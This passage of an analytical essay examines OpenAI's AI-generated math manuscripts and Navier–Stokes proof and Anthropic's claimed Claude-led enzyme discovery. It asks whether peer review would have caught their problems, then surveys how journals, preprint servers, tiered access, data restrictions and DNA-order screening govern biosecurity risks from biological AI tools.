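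This probably doesn't invalidate the result. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If the final Lean statement is right, the theorem is true even if the paper has a mistake. But mathematicians mostly read a proof to learn why something is true, and for that they will use the paper, whose Lemma 8.6 has not been checked by computer. In September, Gregory Eyink, a mathematical physicist at Johns Hopkins University, told Science News in *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* that he doubted anyone had completely verified the proof, "certainly not on the human side".

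Lean also can't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" on his site only meant that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Correct proofs of all ten would have passed a Lean check. A referee who knew the literature could have caught the mistake, although experts miss papers too, as Bloom did.

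A Lean check also cannot establish that a theorem matters, since dull and famous theorems pass in the same way. Mathematicians have to judge that.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on GitHub from an evaluation that gave its unreleased model about 4,000 problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families, each of which can include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The number of separate discoveries is therefore much closer to 372 than to 722, even if every manuscript is correct.

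International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* mentions a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question in theoretical computer science, and a claimed answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. Another manuscript contains a claimed proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns where a function closely tied to the prime numbers equals zero. That manuscript didn't follow the standard procedure, and people edited the text to make it easier to read.

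About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI said some of the others could contain errors and described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers. It promised to fix problems quickly and keep earlier versions public, much as arXiv does. A company representative said OpenAI had released about half the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. This is roughly consistent with the Lean figure, though the two sources may count results differently.

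The first errors came to light within a day. On 7 October OpenAI took down three of the manuscripts over a wrong sign, which broke the reasoning in one of them and a construction used by the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The company also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements, which brought the total changed or withdrawn to 17 of the 722, or 2.4%. OpenAI says it found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae later credited outside experts with spotting the error behind the withdrawals, though the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

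More errors are likely. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some to have serious mistakes, and he worries mainly about the proofs without Lean code. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This seems like good advice, because nobody needed all 722 on the same day, and readers would have known from the start which results a computer had checked.

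Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve. If each family corresponds to one problem, the published results cover about 9% of the 4,000. The model's success rate may be higher, because OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough. A referee would probably have asked for the full count and the prompts, neither of which OpenAI published.

Experts who have looked at the manuscripts disagree about their quality. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a leading advocate of Lean, went through 30 in number theory and found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the ones he looked at were better at citing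 other people's work. Michael Douglas of Harvard, however, said the release began a new era for mathematics.

In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), Melissa Lee of Monash University describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and couldn't understand it. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Journals have an advantage here, because an editor can make authors rewrite a paper until other people can follow it. But an unreadable proof with a sound Lean check may still be correct, so a journal that rejected it could lose a valid result.

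Journals would also struggle with the number of manuscripts. At two referees each, the 722 manuscripts would need 1,444 reports, many of them on long arguments in specialised fields. OpenAI has not announced submitting any of them, or the Navier–Stokes proof, to a journal. A commenter on *Slopocalypse*, a post by the mathematical physicist Peter Woit, wrote about Hexagon, a new preprint archive for mathematics that authors can't or don't want to put on arXiv. Its contributors only have to believe in good faith that the work is correct and interesting, and make an honest effort to cite earlier work.

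### Who could make OpenAI wait

Mathematicians have tried to influence how OpenAI releases its results, and more than 8,000 signed a statement criticising the haste of its Navier–Stokes announcement. The dispute led to an independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, which published recommendations on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's major release. OpenAI consulted the group and says it drew on the advice.

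But one of the group's first requests was that companies stop testing advanced problems on models nobody else can use. It feared that mathematics would split into two tiers, with the laboratories far ahead of everyone else, according to The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*. OpenAI released the results of that kind of testing anyway, and the group had no way to stop it. Woit writes that the company ignored the recommendations completely. This is slightly overstated, because the group also asked for more transparency, and OpenAI did publish computing estimates and a correction policy.

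The Association for Human Mathematics, which campaigns for mathematics led by people, asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Its 752 members already pledge not to work with commercial AI companies, so the boycott will probably have little effect on OpenAI unless many others join.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results and published the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of a well-known hypothesis about how fast algorithms can be. The third result is part of another Millennium Prize problem and concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory has a sound mathematical basis, but the company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The physicists want to be convinced that the proof is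 correct before they release it.

This is closer to peer review than anything OpenAI did with the 722 manuscripts, and it may save other people from reading a thousand pages of faulty mathematics. However, a journal's referees would have finished before the announcement. OpenAI has already announced that its model succeeded, and only the committee can check that claim until the proof is published.

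### Claude's enzyme

Anthropic announced its own discovery on 23 September. Biologists in its new laboratory asked Claude to search a huge collection of DNA sequences for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. One agent noticed a repeating DNA pattern next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria.

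Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Its repeats resemble those of CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, wrote on X that "we suspect" ART "could represent a new gene editing mechanism". Shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly afterwards.

The evidence supports a much smaller claim. Anthropic's scientists did some laboratory tests, but they don't yet know what the system does. Aaron Engelhart, who works on genetics at the University of Minnesota, called the results "very interesting" but preliminary, and said they didn't demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. Feng Zhang of MIT, one of the pioneers of CRISPR editing, called the work "genuinely intriguing" in Anthropic's own news release. Anthropic has not published the research in a peer-reviewed journal. According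 to 24tv.ua's *Лаборатория Anthropic совершила научный прорыв, что затмевает легендарную технологию CRISPR*, the company said it was important to share such results early to show what Claude can do and what the company is working on, so that other scientists can see it.

A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same system for four years. They hadn't published their findings. They had used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, sharing key findings about the enzymes with it, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mestre worries that Anthropic used this material to train later models. The company replied that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists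 can't see them, and that it knew of no earlier published work on the system.

NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It adds that Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme itself, and that the company claims only to have recognised the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found that pattern too, more than a year earlier.

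### Credit and correctness

Mestre's complaint makes Anthropic's claim that Claude found the system with only high-level direction from scientists less certain, but it doesn't make the biology less likely to be right. If his group found the same pattern in its own work, that is evidence the pattern is real, even if Claude got a hint from his chats. Neither group has shown publicly what the system does, so Amodei could be wrong about gene editing whoever deserves the credit.

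OpenAI faces a similar dispute. It started work on the Millennium Prize problems on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them. The rumours turned out to be about Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had used several AI models, including OpenAI's, to solve a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof also used an outside force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that approach, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, mathematicians in Madrid, had developed the approach, and both teams relied heavily on their work.

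OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public. It thinks it unlikely that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but says it "cannot rule out" the possibility. This is a weaker denial than Anthropic's, though perhaps a more candid one. There is also an innocent explanation for the shared approach. OpenAI had set separate groups of agents to work on all four versions of the problem, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which presumably included the Madrid pair's papers. But the rumour was still useful to OpenAI as a sign that problems like these were now within reach.

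Peer review would probably have caught some of this. A referee of the enzyme paper would surely have asked what the system does, and an editor could have made Anthropic run more experiments or drop the talk of gene editing. Referees would also have asked for the exact prompts, which Anthropic's scientists didn't describe. Those prompts matter a lot to the claim that Claude worked mostly by itself. Referees of the Navier–Stokes paper could have insisted on proper credit for Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

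Referees would have had much more trouble with Mestre's claim, because they compare a paper with the published literature and his work wasn't in it. An editor looking for experts on these enzymes might have written to Copenhagen, but only by luck. Referees also couldn't have searched Claude's training data. At most, a journal could have asked Anthropic to explain in writing where the data came from, as *Nature*'s referees did with DeepSeek, and Anthropic has already given its answer to the press.

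The two fields differ most in what an outsider needs in order to check the central claim. Anyone who doubts the Navier–Stokes theorem can download the Lean code, read the final statement and run the check without help from OpenAI. Neither the unreleased model nor the quarrel with Buckmaster affects this check.

Researchers can also start checking Anthropic's finding on a computer, by looking for the repeats in the same DNA sequences, if the company says which sequences it used. But to find out what the enzyme does, a laboratory has to make it, put it into living bacteria, expose them to viruses and compare them with bacteria that lack it. Another laboratory then has to get the same result. If it doesn't, Anthropic may be wrong, or the second team may have used the wrong strain, and it would be hard to tell which without the original materials and protocols.

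## What journals and preprint servers can still require of biological AI work

Anthropic announced its enzyme without submitting a paper, so no editor could set conditions. Many people who build AI models for biology still submit papers. At the National Academies workshop, whose proceedings appeared in 2025, editors, funders and developers discussed what journals should ask of people who submit such work. They disagreed about whether a journal is a sensible place to stop dangerous work.

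### Gatekeepers or last in line

Richard Sever of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press, a co-founder of bioRxiv, said journals can and should be gatekeepers of information that should not circulate widely. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, described journals as the last step in the process and wanted risk assessment and access controls to come before submission. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan went further and said publication was "way too late in the process" to stop anything, according to the National Academies' *Potential Solutions and Considerations for Implementation* (2025).

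In 2011 two research groups submitted papers on bird flu viruses they had modified in the laboratory, and a US advisory board that included Imperiale recommended leaving out the details of the mutations. The journals, the authors and the National Institutes of Health didn't follow the advice, and a World Health Organization panel supported full publication because of the work's value to public health. Afterwards the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to look closely at such papers in its own journals. The society has asked authors for changes, but by the time of the workshop it had rejected no papers on safety or security grounds. Perhaps few dangerous papers arrive, but it is also hard to refuse finished work when the authors can take it to another journal.

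Despite their differences, Sever agreed with Vinson that risk analysis should start earlier, with funders and researchers. The participants had more trouble agreeing on who should do it. Girish Patangay of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which funds and builds biological models, said funders can't assess the risks as well as the researchers who know the work. Imperiale said researchers often don't know what the risks are, and that he himself hadn't known about the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, until he joined the advisory board. Jennifer Gibson of Dryad, a repository for research data, didn't think researchers should be responsible for running access controls. Because nobody is clearly responsible for assessing the risks earlier, an editor may well be the first outsider to ask about them.

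Anthony Gitter observed that many tool developers have sidestepped publication, which is a problem for both Sever and Vinson. Journals never see these developers' work, and neither do funders if a company pays for its own research. Several participants suggested that company researchers might benefit from more specific guidelines on what to share. They probably would, but companies can ignore guidelines they dislike.

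### The Microsoft study and its two sets of reviewers

*Science* set conditions for a study by Microsoft, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and several other organisations, which it published on 2 October 2025. The researchers found that AI tools could redesign harmful proteins so that DNA manufacturers' order-screening software often missed them, and that updating the software fixed most of the problem.

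Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft said in a Microsoft Research podcast that the main screening systems had an initial fix within a week or two and that the team wrote its paper within a month. The team then spent between a year and a half and two years deciding what to include in the paper and how to release it.

The first advice to hold back came from Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council. At a workshop in October 2023, he told the team that it probably shouldn't distribute the paper, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The team's web page, *The Paraphrase Project*, dates its first technical report to 27 October 2023. The researchers told DNA manufacturers worldwide about the flaw and the updates around July 2024. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a December 2024 preprint by Wittmann, Alexanian and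 colleagues, gave the first full public account.

The team had asked government agencies, biosecurity organisations and other experts what it could safely say. The National Academies' *Challenges Related to the Dissemination of Biological Study Results, Models, and Tools* (2025) includes James Diggans of Twist's account of this review. He said the reviewers' opinions and tolerance for risk varied widely. The most cautious tended to have an outsized influence, he said, because information was removed from the text until every reviewer was satisfied.

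Such a rule gives each reviewer a veto, which a journal's referees don't have, so adding another expert can only make the text shorter. Nobody could settle the arguments by experiment because, as Diggans pointed out, you can't make the proteins in a laboratory to see whether they would work as weapons. He wanted more formal norms for deciding what counts as a significant information hazard, meaning information that could help someone cause harm. EvolutionaryScale's experts had agreed about ESM3 much more easily.

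The Tech reports that *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the study. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and a leader of the project, recalled in the podcast that the referees wanted some of the sensitive details the authors had withheld. He wasn't surprised, because a scientist replicating the work needs much the same information as a criminal would.

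The authors let an outside organisation decide who could see the sensitive material. That organisation is the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that tries to reduce catastrophic risks from biology. According to Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology*, scientists who want the material tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they intend to do with it, and a committee of biosecurity experts considers the request. The material is divided into tiers, from low-risk summaries up to the software itself, and people who get access sign an agreement with non-disclosure terms. IBBIS can declassify material if the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS could no longer run the scheme. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the scheme permanently.

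Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS said that people from a recognisable institution who have a reason for wanting the data shouldn't find it too hard to get. Anyone IBBIS turns down gets a list of reasons and can dispute them. But Alexanian is also one of the paper's authors, so a critic who wants to test its claims has to apply to an author's employer. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory raised a broader objection to tiered access at the workshop, saying that once anybody has something, it is out of the owner's control. A non-disclosure agreement may discourage leaks, but the owner still can't retrieve data that has leaked.

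The *Science* paper contains much more information than the December preprint, according to Alexanian. The authors asked whether publishing each kind of data would help a criminal more than what was already public, and this let them release more of it openly. They may have decided on some of the additions themselves, but they had already published the shorter version, and the referees asked for more. The journal therefore probably changed what the authors released and widened access for both ordinary readers and the scientists IBBIS approves. Readers can compare the two versions, but the account of what the referees wanted comes from the authors.

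Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. It thanked Vinson and other editors for accepting the arrangement. Vinson had called journals the last step, but her journal was still able to do a good deal at that stage.

### Why these authors accepted conditions

The authors could have withdrawn their paper from *Science*. Their preprint was already public and the manufacturers had the updates, so the repair didn't depend on publication there. But they had little to lose by staying. The withheld material doesn't seem to have had much commercial value, and the DNA manufacturers among the authors share an interest with their competitors in preventing misuse. DeepMind had more to lose commercially by sharing AlphaFold 3's code, and *Nature* let it publish without doing so.

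*Science* could also give the authors things they wanted. Alexanian said some experts found this paper much more convincing than others they had read on AI and biosecurity because it contained more data. Microsoft hopes researchers in other fields will copy the arrangement, which they are more likely to do if a leading journal has accepted it. The authors had also spent months trying to work out how to share the material safely, so the referees were asking for something they already wanted to do.

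The endowment also helped. Horvitz modelled it on one that supports a hundred-year study of AI at Stanford University, and few university laboratories could pay for anything similar. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit, told the workshop that independent academics and small start-ups don't have the resources to set up managed access, and that governments would need to help pay for it. If an editor required managed access, a small laboratory might have to release either everything or nothing.

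### What bioRxiv checks

Some preprints, unlike those on ESM3 and Evo 2, never reach a journal. The server's screening may be the only outside check they receive.

Sever told the workshop that bioRxiv and its medical counterpart, medRxiv, screen submissions for potentially dangerous material. They review submissions more intensively as the apparent risk increases, much as the American Society for Microbiology does. But he accepted that preprint servers evaluate papers much more loosely than clinical journals do, and said the servers need more resources and a process for knowing what to worry about.

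Other participants said that preprint servers work quickly and lack clear guidelines on risk. A server that spent months on each manuscript would lose its main attraction, which is speed. Preprint servers also have less leverage over researchers than journals do, because a preprint doesn't carry the prestige of an accepted paper.

Dryad's staff check every submission for sensitive or private data, and if Dryad decides not to publish something, they refer the author to a repository with more controlled access. Gibson said Dryad was the only general repository that reviews the data it publishes. bioRxiv could make similar referrals when someone submits a dangerous method, but it would need somewhere suitable to send them.

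### Counting sensitive preprints

Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, tried to measure how much sensitive material bioRxiv makes public. They used a program to search the titles and abstracts of 52,713 English-language preprints from 2024 and 2025. The search terms, which included the names of dangerous pathogens and toxins, came from an international control list and a US policy that the government has since rescinded. The search kept 2,361 preprints, or 4.5%.

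The team then gave the 1,000 most recent of these preprints to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, which scored each from 0 (no evidence) to 5 (explicit evidence) on 17 criteria. Nine criteria covered dual-use research of concern, the official category for the most worrying dual-use work, and three covered pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. The team devised the other five to catch excessive technical detail. They had each preprint scored three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and flagged any that averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

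It flagged 232 of the 1,000 (23.2%). Of these, 114 met the threshold on dual-use research, 142 on pandemic potential and 53 on technical detail, with some overlap, and 13 met it in all three groups. The 23.2% applies only to preprints that passed the keyword search. If the same share held for all 2,361, about 550 preprints would be flagged, or roughly 1% of the 52,713.

As a check, Sharma and colleagues scored 500 random bioRxiv preprints that the keyword search had excluded and 500 random arXiv preprints. These averaged 0.020 and 0.001 across all the criteria, compared with 1.162 for the main sample. The method can therefore distinguish papers about dangerous pathogens from papers on other subjects. The check doesn't show that a language model can distinguish dangerous papers about pathogens from harmless ones, which is what bioRxiv's staff need. Experts would have to read a good sample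 of the preprints to find out, and the team acknowledges that it has no large-scale human validation.

One criterion is whether the research involves a pathogen that could plausibly spread widely among people. This makes false alarms likely, because an abstract about a vaccine against such a pathogen might score highly. Missed cases are also likely, because the most sensitive details usually appear in the methods section or the supplement, which the team didn't examine.

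The results also depend heavily on the model. A second one, gpt-oss-120b, gave the screened preprints an average of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. Nor did GPT-4.1 always agree with itself. The team measured its consistency over the three runs with a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Researchers usually want at least 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. GPT-4.1's values ranged from 0.332 to 0.797, so none of the 17 criteria reached the higher standard. By the team's count, only eight met the lower one. The two least consistent criteria were among those the team had devised itself.

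The paper also mixes up the names of some criteria. In the list of definitions, the fourth criterion is which species a pathogen can infect, but in the table of alpha values it is how easily the pathogen spreads. A referee would probably have caught this.

The keyword search is the most serious weakness for biological AI. A preprint announcing a general protein-design model might not name a dangerous pathogen in its abstract, in which case the search would discard it. Sharma and colleagues point out that official rules built around lists of pathogens miss much of what AI models produce, but their search has the same gap. They also can't tell how well bioRxiv's screening works, because they have no figures for the manuscripts it turned away.

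Even so, a better version of this method could help with Sever's shortage of resources. About 550 preprints over two years is roughly five a week, which a few specialists could read properly.

Sharma and colleagues also propose that preprint servers let authors declare sensitive content by ticking a box, and that journals keep abstracts open but limit detailed methods to verified researchers. Journals tried self-declaration in a pilot from 2017 to 2019, using a form that asked authors to describe the oversight of any dual-use research in a free-text box, but the answers didn't show how anyone had assessed the risk. More structured questions might work better, but authors would still have to recognise the risk, and Imperiale thinks many don't.

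### Controls that don't depend on a paper

Journals and preprint servers cannot impose requirements on a company that trains a biological model, sells access to it, and never submits or posts a manuscript. Some of the recent proposals could still affect the company because they apply to the model, its training data or its funding.

In January 2026, NTI published a framework by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello for managed access to biological AI tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a blog post by an academic at the University of Virginia, summarises it. The framework sorts the tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could use a low-risk tool, such as one that predicts which proteins interact, without any checks. For tools at the high end, such as a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, users might have to document their project and work under their institution's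 oversight. The checks also depend on whether users get the model's weights or only an online service.

This could work for a company that publishes nothing, since the company still has users to check. But the company would have to adopt the framework voluntarily unless a government or funder required it. The framework also isn't ready yet. In a post the following month, Yassif wrote that NTI still had to define clear risk tiers and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access in practice.

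Academics may be harder to persuade to adopt managed access than companies that already keep their models closed. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, whose author serves on promotion committees, reports that it took years to get such committees to value open-source software. Most of them still wouldn't see a managed-access release as a comparable contribution. A university group would also have to pay to run the service for years.

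Journals could help by accepting managed access as a way of meeting their rules on code, and by making sure referees can use the model. PLOS Computational Biology already lets authors restrict code for dual-use reasons, and *Science* now has a precedent. Yassif told the workshop that managed access would have to fit journals' policies to work in practice. But editors would need to ask for evidence of the danger, because otherwise a company could claim the exception to protect its business.

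Limits on training data would apply before anyone builds a model. In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026) propose sorting new pathogen data into five levels, based on how much the data would help an AI model learn dangerous abilities. The vast majority of biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. The highest level would cover data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous.

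Scientists would use the most sensitive data in a trusted research environment. They would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and take away only results that had passed a check, as researchers in England already do with health records. They couldn't take away the weights of any model they trained on highly hazardous data.

The evidence for the proposal comes partly from ESM3 and Evo 2, which did worse on viruses after their developers left out viral data. Some of the same researchers later trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people, and its predictions about those viruses improved. Leaving data out therefore protects people only while others can't easily put it back, which is a good argument for controlling the data itself.

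Neither Yassif nor Bloomfield and colleagues want to remove data that is already public. Yassif thinks removing it would probably fail and could harm public health research, and she argues that most of the data future models will need doesn't exist yet. She may be right about the amount, but Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone. If models can learn enough from sequences, many of which are public, the levels would need revising. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because scientists would need to share data quickly.

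A company that never publishes would still have to apply for restricted data held by others. If it produced the data in its own laboratory, the limits would affect it only if a law required them. Bloomfield and colleagues hope that governments will turn their levels into regulations.

Many journals require authors to deposit sequences in a public database before publication. A virologist whose data is restricted under the new system couldn't meet this requirement. For the system to work, editors would have to accept a deposit in a controlled repository instead, and referees would have to examine the data there.

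Investors could ask about risks even earlier. NTI leads the Bio Funders Compact, which began in 2024 and encourages governments, foundations and venture capital firms to review biosecurity before they fund a project. Because this review doesn't depend on journals, it could affect a start-up that never publishes. But the founding signatories that the National Academies list work on epidemics and global health security, so commercial investors would have to join before the compact could affect many AI companies.

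Screening of DNA orders, which the Microsoft team set out to improve, doesn't depend on journals either. A company that has never published still needs DNA to make the proteins it designs, and often buys it from a manufacturer. More than 40 companies and organisations in ten countries belong to the industry's screening consortium, which Diggans chairs. Wittmann said in the podcast that many other lines of defence are needed, and Diggans said he was relieved to hear it.
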